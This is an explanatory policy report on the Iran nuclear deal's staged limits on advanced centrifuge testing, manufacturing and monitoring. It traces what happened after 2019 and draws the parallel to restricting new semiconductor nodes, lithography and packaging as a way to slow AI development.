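# Limits on centrifuge testing in the Iran nuclear deal as a model for restricting the development of new chip processes

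## Background: centrifuges, chip generations and limits on development

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), or Iran nuclear deal, is a 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Many of its limits applied to things inspectors could count or weigh, such as centrifuges and the uranium they enrich. A smaller group covered research. Iran could keep testing better centrifuges than those it used in production, but only listed types, in small numbers, in a set order, and without keeping the uranium they enriched.

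Some people now want to slow the improvement of the chips that run artificial intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers are heading towards AI much smarter than humans without knowing how to control it, which risks human extinction. It also argues that AI advances through large numbers of specialised chips as well as better algorithms. If this is right, a limit on AI that ignored the next generation of chips would become less effective as those chips arrived.

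The question is whether governments could use the JCPOA's rules on centrifuge research as a model for restricting new chip processes, lithography machines and packaging in stages, and verify compliance, while civilian semiconductor research continues. No published proposal seems to work this out in detail. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which pairs limits on computing power with limits on research, probably comes closest, but most of the parallel still has to be worked out.

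Iran concluded the deal in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the UN Security Council endorsed it unanimously, according to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work. *The Final Deal* (2015), from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), contains the full text. Iran agreed to cap its enrichment capacity and its stock of uranium, to rebuild a reactor at Arak so that it would not yield weapons-grade plutonium, and to accept closer monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the other parties agreed to lift the UN, EU and US sanctions tied to the nuclear programme. A Joint Commission of all the participants would settle questions about the deal and approve certain activities. According to the Council of the EU's *Iran's nuclear agreement*, the deal took effect on 18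 October 2015 ("adoption day"), implementation began on 16 January 2016, the United States withdrew on 8 May 2018, and UN sanctions returned on 28 September 2025, three weeks before the planned termination on 18 October 2025.

### Enrichment, cascades and breakout time

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that fuels most reactors and uranium bombs. Enrichment raises that share to between 3% and 5% for a typical power reactor and to about 90% for a weapon. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants have to separate them by the small difference in their weight.

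A gas centrifuge separates uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Operators convert the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), and feed it into the rotor, a tall hollow cylinder that spins at very high speed inside a vacuum casing. The spinning pushes the heavier molecules outward more strongly, so the gas near the axis has a slightly higher proportion of uranium-235 than the gas near the wall. Gas circulating along the length of the rotor then carries the two towards opposite ends, where fixed tubes draw off one stream with slightly more uranium-235 and one with slightly less.

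A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly. Whitaker (2019), in *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics*, a training manual for IAEA inspectors, gives the example of a centrifuge with a separation factor of 1.5, meaning that the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is 1.5 times as high in the enriched stream as in the depleted one. Natural uranium, which is 0.71% uranium-235, leaves this machine as an enriched stream at 0.87% and a depleted stream at 0.58%. To enrich it further, operators pipe centrifuges together into a cascade, in which each stage sends its enriched stream to the next stage up and its depleted stream to the stage below. Whitaker's example cascade needs 11 stages to reach just under 3%. Each machine also handles less than 2 kg of uranium a day, so every stage needs many machines in parallel, and a cascade that delivers 80 kg a day uses 7,896 of them.

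Oelrich and Barzashka explain in *How a Centrifuge Works* that the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for a bomb, and that only the way the pipes connect them has to change.

Engineers rate machines and plants in separative work units (SWU), a measure of enrichment effort. The calculation assigns every kilogram of uranium a "value" that depends only on its fraction x of uranium-235:

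V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

The separative work is the value of everything that comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in:

SWU = P · V(x_P) + W · V(x_W) − F · V(x_F)

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and x_P, x_W and x_F are their uranium-235 fractions. Making 1 kg of uranium at 3% from about 6 kg of natural uranium takes 3.8 SWU. A kilogram at 90% takes around 200. Whitaker puts the IAEA's "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, an amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235, at roughly 5,000 SWU, while a large power reactor needs fuel worth 100,000 to 150,000 SWU every year. So a plant big enough to fuel one reactor could, on these figures, make more than twenty significant quantities a year instead. (Oelrich and Barzashka give a more cautious factor of ten.)

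If the waste stays at 0.25% throughout, the formula implies that enriching uranium to 3% takes about three-fifths of the effort needed to reach 90%, because most of the unwanted uranium-238 has gone by then. A country with a stock of reactor-grade uranium therefore has much less enrichment left to do for a bomb, so it makes sense to limit stocks as well as centrifuges.

A centrifuge's output grows in proportion to the length of its rotor and rises steeply with its speed. Both are hard to increase, because a faster rotor needs a material that is very strong for its weight, and a long one passes through speeds at which it can shake itself to pieces. Voûte and Lincy (2021) trace Iran's progress in *Beyond the IR-1*. Iran's first production machine, the IR-1, has an aluminium rotor and produces about 0.8 SWU a year in a cascade. For the later IR-6, which probably uses carbon fibre, Iran claims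 10 SWU a year. Such claims deserve some discount, because Iran rated its IR-2m and IR-4 machines at 6 SWU, while some outside experts put their working output at 3 or 4. Even after a discount of that size, the IR-6 would produce several times as much as an IR-1.

Better centrifuges shorten breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb once it decided to. Breakout time depends on the state's total enrichment capacity and on how much uranium it already holds, at what enrichment. With the same stock and the same number of machines, centrifuges with twice the capacity halve the enrichment time. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* cites US officials who said that Iran's breakout time was two to three months before the deal and that compliance lengthened it to a year. *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for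 U.S. Policy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the limits on making and testing advanced centrifuges helped keep it there. The negotiators wanted a year so that other governments would have time to respond.

Breakout time is a rough measure. It covers the time needed to produce the material for a bomb but not the time needed to build one. It also assumes that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government long thought it more likely to use secret ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes a State Department official who defended the measure as "a useful metric to help quantify" what the negotiators wanted and as something that helped to sell the deal politically.

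### Wafers, nodes, EUV and packaging

Chips are made on a wafer, a thin polished disc of very pure silicon, most often 300 mm across. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), written for ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, describes the process. The factory, or fab, deposits a thin film of material on the wafer and coats it with a light-sensitive layer called resist. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate and shrinks the pattern onto the resist. Chemicals or gases then etch the pattern into the wafer, and a beam of ions may adjust how well parts of it conduct electricity. The fab repeats these steps for each layer. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, which must align to within nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The process involves thousands of steps and can take more than three months. At the end, a diamond saw cuts the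 wafer into a few dozen large chips or thousands of small ones.

A process node is a generation of this manufacturing technology. The industry gives nodes labels such as "7 nm", "3 nm" and "2 nm", each marking a generation with denser circuits. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, the number has not indicated the size of a chip's smallest feature for at least a decade. Chipmakers now increase density partly by building upwards and using new materials. For most of the industry's history, the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) on a chip of a given size and cost doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. That trend shows signs of slowing.

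Lithography determines how small the transistors can be. EUV lithography prints with extreme ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 13.5 nm, far shorter than the deep ultraviolet light of older machines. According to ASML's *How microchips are made*, fabs use EUV for the most critical layers, those with the smallest features, and older machines for the rest. Chipmakers can also get finer detail without a shorter wavelength by building up one layer's pattern in two or four passes. A node results from many tools and techniques, of which EUV is the best known.

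Packaging used to be a simple last step that mounted the finished chip on a base connecting it to the rest of the device. Advanced packaging joins several chips and stacks of memory so closely that they work almost as one chip, either side by side on a shared connecting layer or on top of each other. Data then travels a shorter distance, which saves time and energy. The crowding also concentrates heat, and a single graphics processor used for AI already gives off about a kilowatt. Advanced packaging makes progress harder to limit because it can make a system faster without a new node.

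Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Stray particles and other faults spoil some chips on every wafer, and large chips are the most likely to be hit. Twenty scattered defects would hardly matter on a wafer with thousands of small chips, but they could ruin close to a third of the chips on a wafer with sixty large ones. A process that works in a laboratory may still have too low a yield to be worth running. As a hypothetical example, suppose a wafer holds sixty AI chips and only fifteen work at first, a yield of 25%. If engineers raise the yield to 75%, the fab gets forty-five good chips from each wafer, three times as many, without new machines or extra silicon. Wafer starts per month, the usual measure of a fab's scale, would not change.

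### Possession, production and development

An agreement about a technology can limit what a party has, how fast it can make more, or whether it may learn to make something better. The JCPOA did all three. It capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg of UF6, enriched to no more than 3.67%, and limited the Natanz enrichment plant to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges. It also restricted development by allowing Iran to test only four named types of advanced centrifuge with uranium, without accumulating enriched uranium from the tests.

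The same division fits chips, though only by analogy. A possession limit would cover the AI chips that a country or company already has. Scher and colleagues propose one that would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) together outside monitored facilities. A production limit might cap the number of wafers that fabs start each month. A development limit would apply to work on the next node, lithography machine or packaging method.

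Limits on development are harder to write and to check than the other two, but a cap on production alone restricts only the number of units, and units improve. Suppose an agreement allowed a country 3,000 centrifuges without specifying the type. An inspector who counted 3,000 would report full compliance whatever the type, but the type greatly affects how quickly the country could produce material for weapons. Voûte and Lincy estimate that 3,000 IR-2m machines, starting from natural uranium, could produce enough for five warheads in 20 months, and that 3,000 IR-6 machines could do so in 10. The same calculation gives more than eight years for 3,000 of the older IR-1s.

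Drafters can fix some of this by naming the permitted type, as the JCPOA did for production, or by capping total SWU instead of the number of machines. That works as long as the agreement holds and there are no undeclared plants. But a country that has meanwhile perfected a better centrifuge can install it quickly if the deal breaks down, and can hide the same capacity in a smaller building.

A cap on wafer starts would have the same weakness. If a fab may start 10,000 wafers a month, a denser node puts more transistors on each wafer, higher yield leaves more working chips, and better packaging gets more performance from each chip. The fab could quadruple its output of computing power without exceeding the limit.

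## What the Iran deal allowed for each centrifuge type

The JCPOA capped the IR-1 centrifuges that Iran used for production and set separate rules for the better machines that Iran hoped to install later. Most of these separate rules are in paragraphs 32 to 43 of *Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). For ten years, Iran could build only the types named in the deal and could not test any others, even without uranium.

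A mechanical test spins a centrifuge, usually without uranium, to find out whether it holds together at speed. A test with UF6 also shows how well the machine separates uranium isotopes and whether its parts withstand the gas, which is very corrosive. Paragraph 32 allowed mechanical tests on seven centrifuge types but tests with uranium on only four.

| Type | Mechanical tests | Tests with uranium |
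|---|---|---|
| IR-2m | Up to two single machines | None |
| IR-4 | Up to two single machines | One single machine and a cascade of up to 10 |
| IR-5 | Up to two single machines | One single machine |
| IR-6 | Up to two single machines | Single machines, then small and intermediate cascades; up to 30 machines from year 8.5 |
| IR-6s | Up to two single machines | None |
| IR-7 | Up to two single machines | None |
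| IR-8 | Up to two single machines | Single machines, then small and intermediate cascades; up to 30 machines from year 8.5 |

Iran had the most room to develop the IR-6 and IR-8. It hoped to deploy the IR-8 after year 10 of the deal and kept the IR-6 as a backup, according to *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. The IR-4 had not worked well. Iran had made its bellows, the flexible joint between sections of the rotor, from carbon fibre, which cracks more easily than the steel used in the IR-2m.

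Iran had to move from single machines to small cascades and then to intermediate ones "in a logical sequence". Annex I did not define "small" or "intermediate", but Iran gave the IAEA a confidential plan with approximate numbers. Iran would test roughly 10 IR-6 machines with uranium and then roughly 20, for about equal periods. It would test the IR-8 mechanically for a year, and then with uranium in one machine, then three, then roughly 10, and then roughly 20.

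Engineers learn something new at each step, because a centrifuge that works well alone may do worse in a group. The IR-2m and IR-4 separated more uranium as single machines or in small cascades than in full-size cascades, where the Institute put their output at about 80% of the theoretical figure.

On 16 January 2016, the day implementation began, inspectors found Iran testing one IR-4, a cascade of 10 IR-4s, one IR-5, and IR-6s both singly and in intermediate cascades. Iran had not yet started testing its only IR-8. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) reports these findings and confirms that Iran had taken the steps required for sanctions relief.

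### Testing without keeping the uranium

Under the non-accumulation rule, also in paragraph 32, Iran had to conduct its research without building up enriched uranium. The test centrifuges did enrich uranium, but Iran measured the enriched and depleted streams and then mixed them back together.

In a production cascade, one main pipe carries away the enriched gas and another the depleted gas, and equipment at the end freezes each into its own containers. Paragraph 39 required Iran to join the two streams from its IR-6 and IR-8 cascades with welded pipework, so that nobody could draw off either one separately. The IAEA had to verify the arrangement, and its January 2016 report confirmed that Iran had recombined the streams from the research cascades this way.

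Mixing the streams back together undoes the enrichment completely. In Whitaker's example, the streams at 0.87% and 0.58% uranium-235 would return to the natural 0.71% if all the gas flowed into one pipe. The formula for separative work gives the same result, since the material leaving the test line has the same value as the material that entered it. However long Iran ran the test, it would end with no more enriched uranium than it started with.

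The weld probably mattered because an operator can open a valve quickly and close it again before an inspection. Removing a weld means cutting the pipe, and inspectors, who could visit the plant daily, would have a good chance of noticing the cut.

Under the interim agreement that preceded the JCPOA, Iran had already run its enrichment research without accumulating enriched uranium, as the IAEA (2016) reported to the Security Council. Paragraph 39 calls recombining the streams "established practice".

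The rule kept Iran from stockpiling uranium enriched during tests, but it did little to limit what Iran learned from them. Engineers could still measure how much a centrifuge separated and how long it ran, and find out what made it fail. Only the limits on centrifuge types, numbers and testing order slowed that learning.

### Full-size cascades and named sites

Before the deal, Iran had a cascade of 164 IR-2m machines and another of 164 IR-4s in its pilot plant at Natanz. Paragraphs 33 and 34 of the deal let Iran finish the tests under way until 30 November 2015 or the start of implementation, whichever came later. Iran then had to move the machines to a hall in the main Natanz plant, where the IAEA would monitor them continuously.

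Annex I does not explain why these cascades had to go, though their size suggests two reasons. Iran's production cascades of IR-1s had 164 to 174 machines, so a 164-machine test was close to a rehearsal for production. The two cascades also had a lot of capacity. With the Institute's estimates of 3.7 SWU a year for an IR-2m and 3.8 for an IR-4, they come to about 1,230 SWU a year, roughly a quarter of what all 5,060 permitted IR-1s could do. (The multiplication is not the Institute's.)

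Iran also had to refit the pilot plant, which had six lines for cascades. It kept two lines for small and intermediate tests and adapted two more by removing pipework that full-scale testing would need. It disabled an old IR-1 cascade in another line by taking out the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes. The last line had to stay empty until the research programme needed the space.

The removed centrifuges still existed, however, and Iran also put about 1,000 IR-2m machines from the main plant into storage. The Institute estimated that breakout time would fall from 12 months to seven if Iran reinstalled its stored IR-2ms. Monitoring could quickly show that Iran had taken the machines out of storage, but it could not physically prevent their removal.

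For 15 years, Iran could test centrifuges with uranium only at the pilot plant. It could run mechanical tests only there and at the Tehran Research Centre. Naming the sites made violations easier to recognise, because inspectors who found a centrifuge under test anywhere else would not have to establish its purpose or count Iran's other centrifuges.

Samore (2015), in *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a guide from Harvard's Belfer Center, judged that JCPOA monitoring and national intelligence agencies would probably detect a secret enrichment plant but were less likely to detect secret research on advanced centrifuges. The IAEA confirmed that Iran was testing only at the permitted sites, but this confirmation was limited to "its declared nuclear facilities".

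### From a computer model to a prototype

Paragraph 43 let Iran freely model and simulate new centrifuges on computers, including at universities. For ten years, however, Iran had to give the Joint Commission a full presentation and get its approval before taking a new design to a prototype for mechanical testing.

This meant the limit applied once a design became a physical machine. A ban on modelling would have been very hard for inspectors to check, since a simulation needs only computers and people who understand centrifuges, whereas a prototype needs a rotor, bearings and somewhere to spin it. Testing a prototype is also probably the only way to settle some questions, such as whether a real rotor with small flaws survives at full speed. The drawback was that Iran could keep its design teams together and have new designs ready when the ten years ended.

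Two other rules helped keep Iran from getting around the list of centrifuge types. Under paragraph 81, for ten years Iran could research or carry out uranium isotope separation only with gas centrifuges. This excluded lasers, electromagnetic separation, chemical exchange, gaseous diffusion and aerodynamic methods. Otherwise, Iran could have developed a different technology while complying with every limit on centrifuges. Under paragraph 73, for 15 years Iran needed the Joint Commission's approval to work with any other country or foreign organisation on enrichment, including research.

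### The confidential plan

Paragraph 52 committed Iran to follow its own long-term plan for enrichment and research. Each year, the IAEA would confirm that the nature, scope and scale of Iran's work matched the plan. Iran submitted the plan on the day implementation began. In February 2016, in another report titled *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), the IAEA reported that Iran's enrichment work was in line with the plan.

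The plan was available to the governments in the deal but not to the public. In July 2016 the Associated Press obtained a copy, and the Institute then published the wording of the plan's sections. *Is There a New Secret Side Deal With Iran?*, from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, points out that the plan's existence had always been public. The Institute argued that the contents should have been public too, because they were no more sensitive than the rest of the JCPOA.

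The plan made the staged limit more precise, but Iran described it as a "voluntary commitment". The Institute thought it was unclear what the other parties could do if Iran changed the plan and deployed advanced machines faster after year 10. The deal also required manufacturing to be "consistent" with the plan but did not define "consistent", and by August 2016 people were already disagreeing over how many spare components this allowed.

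### Rotors and the machines that make them

The deal limited manufacturing as well as testing, because a limit on testing would have been less useful if Iran could have built and stored thousands of advanced centrifuges. Paragraph 61 allowed Iran to make centrifuges and parts only for the activities that Annex I permitted. Iran had to replace broken IR-1s from its stock and could make new IR-1s only if that stock fell to 500 or below.

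From the end of year 8, paragraph 63 let Iran make up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, but without rotors. A centrifuge cannot enrich uranium without a rotor, which is among the hardest parts to make. According to the Institute, this stage would let Iran open and test its factories before producing centrifuges on a much larger scale. Two years at that rate would give Iran up to 400 incomplete machines of each type by the end of year 10. After that, it could make complete machines at the same rate and would store them under IAEA monitoring until it needed them.

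Paragraphs 79 and 80 required monitoring of rotor tubes and bellows for 20 years, twice as long as most of the limits on testing. Iran had to declare every tube and bellows it had, including those inside finished centrifuges, and report changes. Inspectors could count and number them. Iran also had to declare its flow-forming machines, which shape metal into thin tubes; its filament-winding machines, which wind carbon fibre into parts; and its mandrels, the forms that give the tubes their shape. The IAEA could monitor this equipment continuously to check that it made parts only for permitted work.

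In February 2016, the IAEA reported that all declared rotor tubes, bellows and rotor assemblies were under continuous monitoring. Because every centrifuge needs a rotor, inspectors could look for secret testing by checking the count for missing rotors, without having to find the test site. The count would not reveal rotors that Iran made on undeclared equipment. Iran stopped implementing these transparency measures on 23 February 2021 (IAEA, 2021).

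### The stages on a calendar

Annex I measures its time limits from 16 January 2016 unless it specifies otherwise. The calendar below combines the annex's dates with those in Iran's plan. Where the plan gives several tests equal time, the dates marked "about" come from dividing the period evenly.

| Date | What the deal and the plan scheduled |
|---|---|
| January 2016 | Tests of one IR-4 and a 10-machine cascade, one IR-5, and roughly 10 IR-6s; mechanical tests of the IR-8 |
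| January 2017 | First IR-8 with uranium |
| About December 2018 | Three IR-8s |
| About April 2020 | Roughly 20 IR-6s |
| About October 2020 | Roughly 10 IR-8s |
| About September 2022 | Roughly 20 IR-8s |
| January 2024 (end of year 8) | Manufacture of IR-6s and IR-8s without rotors |
| July 2024 (year 8.5) | Up to 30 IR-6s and up to 30 IR-8s |
| January 2026 (end of year 10) | Complete IR-6s and IR-8s; IR-2ms and IR-4s begin to replace IR-1s; end of the rules on new prototypes and other separation methods |
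| July 2027 (middle of year 12) | Full-size test cascades of up to 150 IR-6s and 84 IR-8s |
| January 2029 (end of year 13) | End of Iran's plan |
| January 2031 (end of year 15) | End of the restriction to named test sites |
| January 2036 (end of year 20) | End of monitoring of rotor tubes and bellows |

If year 1 began in January 2016, year 11, when the shift to advanced centrifuges was due, began in January 2026. Some accounts put the shift a year later. *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security*, in Arms Control Today, gives 2027, and the Institute also has year 11 starting then.

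Voûte and Lincy report that Iran began feeding uranium into a single IR-8 in January 2017. The deal broke down before most of the later steps were due.

The deal delayed the use of advanced centrifuges but also let Iran prepare for it. By the end of year 13, Iran planned to have 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s in production, plus one full-size cascade each of IR-6s and IR-8s. The Institute estimated that their combined output would be 14,567 SWU a year, about three times that of the permitted IR-1s, and that breakout time would fall from 12 months to four. It called the breakout estimate preliminary because it assumed that three times the capacity would take a third of the time. In Samore's guide, some contributors expected a breakout time of a few months in year 15, while others expected a few weeks.

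### How much 30 test machines could enrich

The largest tests the deal allowed, starting in July 2024, would have used 30 IR-6s and 30 IR-8s. Their capacity is easy to compare with that of the 5,060 IR-1s, although estimates of each machine's capacity vary.

The Institute's sources said that the IR-6 had achieved 6.8 SWU a year. No IR-8 had yet enriched uranium in 2016, so the Institute took 80% of its theoretical 16.2 SWU, or about 13. It put the IR-1 at 0.9 to 1.0. The multiplication, which is not the Institute's, gives:

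- 30 IR-6s: 30 × 6.8 = 204 SWU a year
- 30 IR-8s: 30 × 13 = 390 SWU a year
- 5,060 IR-1s: 5,060 × 0.9 to 1.0 = 4,554 to 5,060 SWU a year

The IR-6 test would have had 4% to 4.5% of the production plant's capacity, and the IR-8 test about 8%. Together, the 60 machines would have had 12% to 13% of the plant's capacity. Even if Iran had cut the welds and rearranged the pipes, the machines would have needed more than eight years to do the roughly 5,000 SWU of work required to produce one significant quantity from natural uranium.

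The tests look larger if we use Iran's own claims of 10 SWU for the IR-6 and up to 24 for the IR-8. With those numbers, and Voûte and Lincy's lower estimate of 0.8 for the IR-1, the test machines would have had about a quarter of the production plant's capacity. But *Iran's Centrifuges*, from Iran Watch, which also published Voûte and Lincy's study, notes that Iran may have been measuring kilograms of UF6 instead of uranium, which would make its figures 1.47 times as high. Dividing Iran's claims by 1.47 gives 6.8 for the IR-6 and 16.3 for the IR-8, almost exactly the figures the Institute's sources gave. This makes the lower estimate of the test machines' capacity more plausible.

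The tests mattered mainly because of the machines Iran might build later. By the Institute's estimates for full-size cascades, about 780 IR-6s or 390 IR-8s would match the enrichment capacity of all 5,060 IR-1s. Iran could make 390 IR-8s in two years at the rate allowed after year 10.

### Named types or a cap on performance

The negotiators could have limited performance directly. In August 2014, almost a year before the deal, the Institute's *Centrifuge Research and Development Limitations in Iran* proposed that Iran's research stop at machines comparable to the IR-2m for the length of an agreement. Under the proposal, a rotor could spin at no more than 500 metres a second and have an effective length of no more than 1.2 metres. Those limits give a theoretical maximum of 6.8 SWU a year, using a formula based on speed and length.

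The Institute argued that Iran had no economic need for anything better, because it would not be able to compete with exporters such as Russia for decades, if ever. It also worried about secret plants. If the IR-8 had 16 times the output of an IR-1, as Iran claimed, 1,125 of them could replace the 18,000 IR-1s that Iran had at the time. Iran could also make them in a smaller factory, with fewer suspicious purchases abroad.

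This cap would have excluded the IR-6 and IR-8, the two machines that the JCPOA gave Iran the most room to develop. The Institute later estimated their theoretical outputs at 8.1 and 16.2 SWU, respectively. The IR-6's achieved output was 6.8 SWU, equal to the cap, so an agreement would have had to specify whether the cap applied to theoretical or achieved output. The Institute preferred theoretical output because achieved output was hard to define unambiguously and Iran might regard the data as sensitive.

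The proposal also tied the size of a test to the size of a production cascade. Iran had usually tested about 20 IR-1s together, or 11% to 12% of a full cascade, and the Institute wanted a similar ratio for advanced machines. For the full-size cascades in Iran's plan, that ratio would permit tests of about 18 IR-6s and 10 IR-8s. The JCPOA's limit of 30 for each type was more generous for the more powerful IR-8, since it was 36% of a full IR-8 cascade and 20% of a full IR-6 cascade.

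Naming the permitted types lets an inspector compare a centrifuge with an agreed description without measuring its performance. It also forbids every type not on the list, including those nobody has thought of yet. Before implementation began, the parties agreed on a template for describing eight types, including the IR-1, as paragraph 54 required.

The weakness of a list of types is that engineers can improve a machine without changing its name. The Institute found nothing in the plan or the public parts of the deal that stopped Iran from raising the IR-4's rotor speed during the first ten years. Such work would probably need imported materials and equipment, some of which required approval. The list of types would not prevent it, but a cap on speed, length and theoretical output would.

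The JCPOA used performance to decide how many IR-2ms and IR-4s Iran could install in years 11 to 13. Paragraph 55 called for an agreed way to measure that performance, which the Joint Commission set out in *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution to the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4* (2016), published by the EEAS. The IAEA would choose a cascade at random. Iran would run it on natural uranium for nine hours to let it settle, then collect all its output over the next three. Iran and the IAEA would weigh the material, and each would analyse half of the samples. They could then calculate the separative work per machine from the weights and uranium-235 fractions, and scale it up to a year.

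The procedure required testing the cascade's output twice at the normal gas flow and averaging the results. It also required tests at flows 15% above and below normal, and all of the tests were to be repeated every eight months. The IR-1 needed no new test because the procedure set its output at 1.0 SWU.

Iran's plan set the number of centrifuges it could install based on their measured output. Iran could install 3,500 IR-4s if each produced 3.6 SWU a year or less, and 2,500 if each produced 5 or more. Between those values, the number fell as output rose, so a result of 3.8 would allow about 3,300. This kept total capacity near 12,500 SWU a year, whichever type of centrifuge Iran chose.

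But above 5 SWU a year per centrifuge, the number of centrifuges Iran could install stopped falling. If Iran improved the IR-4 to 6 SWU, it could still install 2,500 and would have 15,000 SWU a year, a fifth more than the formula otherwise allowed. The Institute pointed out that this rewarded Iran for making its rotors spin faster.

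## What the testing limits achieved and what could not be reversed

For more than three years, Iran's tests of advanced centrifuges barely grew. In January 2016, Iran was running cascades of roughly 10 IR-6 machines with uranium. In May 2019, a year after the United States left the deal, it was still using 10 IR-6s with uranium, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours arms control agreements. The IAEA (2019) reported at the end of that month that the main Natanz plant still had no more than 5,060 IR-1s and that Iran had enriched no uranium above 3.67%.

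Iran made even less progress with the IR-8. Its plan would have let it test three together from about December 2018, but it never tested more than one.

### The dispute over "roughly 10"

Iran's confidential plan allowed an IR-6 cascade of "roughly 10" machines and, later, one of "roughly 20". David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security reported that Iran had at one point run 13 to 15 machines. In *Update on Iran's Compliance with the JCPOA Nuclear Limits* (2017), Albright wrote that most people took "roughly 10" to mean ten, plus or minus one. The Trump administration and its European allies insisted on ten, and Albright assumed that Iran had then complied.

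The extra machines made little difference to breakout time. At the Institute's estimate of 6.8 SWU a year each, five more IR-6s add 34 SWU a year, less than 1% of the permitted IR-1s' capacity. But this limit existed to slow learning, and a cascade of 15 is 50% larger than a cascade of 10. Because the plan did not define "roughly", governments had to settle the number by diplomatic pressure.

The IAEA had not reported this as a breach, and Albright, a frequent critic of how governments enforced the deal, faulted the agency for leaving several such matters out of its quarterly reports. The agency had routinely stated that Iran's research used centrifuges "within the limits defined in the JCPOA". *UN atomic watchdog raises questions of Iran’s centrifuge use*, an Associated Press story carried by CFJC Today, pointed out that the agency changed this in May 2019 to centrifuges "specified in the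 JCPOA". With the new wording, the agency still vouched for the types of centrifuge but no longer for their number.

By then Iran had installed 33 IR-6s, although it had fed uranium into only 10. The plan did not allow it to test roughly 20 until about April 2020, or up to 30 until July 2024. Because these limits referred to testing, Iran could argue that the 23 idle machines did not count. The other governments could reply that Iran would not have installed them unless it meant to use them. In a footnote, the IAEA wrote only that "technical discussions" were continuing.

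Broken machines caused a different dispute. The IR-6 has two rotor tubes joined by one bellows, and the IR-8 has four tubes and three bellows. Iran made these bellows from carbon fibre, and many failed. By August 2017 it had built eight IR-8 rotor assemblies, although the deal let it test no more than two machines mechanically and one with uranium. All but one of the eight then broke, as did many IR-6 machines, which Albright called "accidental compliance". Iran began running a shorter model called the IR-6s, which has a single tube and no bellows.

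The breakages also gave Iran a reason to make more rotors. The deal allowed it to manufacture what its permitted research required, and if seven out of eight machines break, keeping even one running requires a lot of spares. Albright thought Iran could replace the broken machines within weeks or at most a few months, and might build far more than before on the grounds that they broke so often. Inspectors could count the new rotors but could not tell from the count whether Iran was replacing losses or building up a stock. For the IR-1, the deal had avoided this problem by letting Iran make new machines only to maintain a stock of 500. Iran's plan had no such number for the IR-6 or IR-8. Requiring Iran to hand over a broken rotor for each new one would probably have been enough to solve this.

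Albright also reported an allegation that Iran was using permitted quality checks on IR-8 rotors at a workshop called Kalaye Electric to do extra mechanical testing. Such testing is difficult to police because a technician who spins a rotor to check its workmanship also learns how the design behaves at speed.

### From 20 machines to 164

On 5 September 2019, President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would drop all its commitments on centrifuge research. Two days later Iran told the IAEA (2019) that it would install more advanced centrifuges in the pilot plant at Natanz. *IAEA confirms Iran's installation of advanced centrifuges* (2019), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports that the agency's inspectors found 22 IR-4s, one IR-5, 30 IR-6s and three short IR-6s already installed or being installed.

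Iran quickly undid the non-accumulation rule by changing the pipework so that it could collect the enriched and depleted streams separately. By 25 September, 20 days after Rouhani's announcement, the IAEA found that every cascade already installed in two of the research lines was either accumulating enriched uranium or ready to do so. Iran also told the agency on 25 September that it planned a full production-size cascade of 164 IR-6s.

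The table below tracks the largest IR-6 cascade, using IAEA reports, Voûte and Lincy's history of the programme, and information from the Arms Control Association. The months are approximate and counted from when Iran dropped the limits.

| Date | Largest IR-6 cascade | What Iran was doing with it | Months since previous row | Months since limits ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 10 | Testing without keeping the uranium | – | – |
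| September 2019 | 20 | Accumulating uranium, or ready to | 4 | Under 1 |
| Early 2020 | 72 | Testing with uranium | 5 | 5 |
| June 2020 | 135 | Testing with uranium | 4 | 9 |
| November 2020 | 110 | Accumulating uranium | 5 | 14 |
| August 2021 | 164 | Enriching up to 60% | 9 | 23 |
| November 2021 | 166 | Installed at Fordow, a second site | 3 | 26 |

The drop from 135 to 110 may reflect broken machines, though Iran was also preparing to move its research cascades to the main plant.

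Under the deal, Iran would not have begun testing a full-size cascade of up to 150 IR-6 machines until July 2027, but it had 164 of these machines about six years earlier. It passed 30 machines more than four years ahead of the deal's schedule.

Iran took much less time to bring back machines it already owned. By November 2019 it had reinstalled a cascade of 164 IR-2ms and one of 164 IR-4s, the two full-size test cascades the deal had made it dismantle. Albright and Stricker (2019), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis*, described several of Iran's violations at this point as not fully reversible. The version published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank critical of the deal, gives Iran's total capacity as 6,200 SWU a year, up from 4,550 and 36% above what the JCPOA allowed (FDD 2019). By the Institute's estimates of each machine's output, the two reinstalled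 cascades would account for about three-quarters of the increase.

A full-size cascade of older centrifuges took about two months to restore because the machines were in storage and needed only plumbing and installation. A full-size cascade of IR-6s took up to 23 months because it also needed new rotors and bellows that would survive operation.

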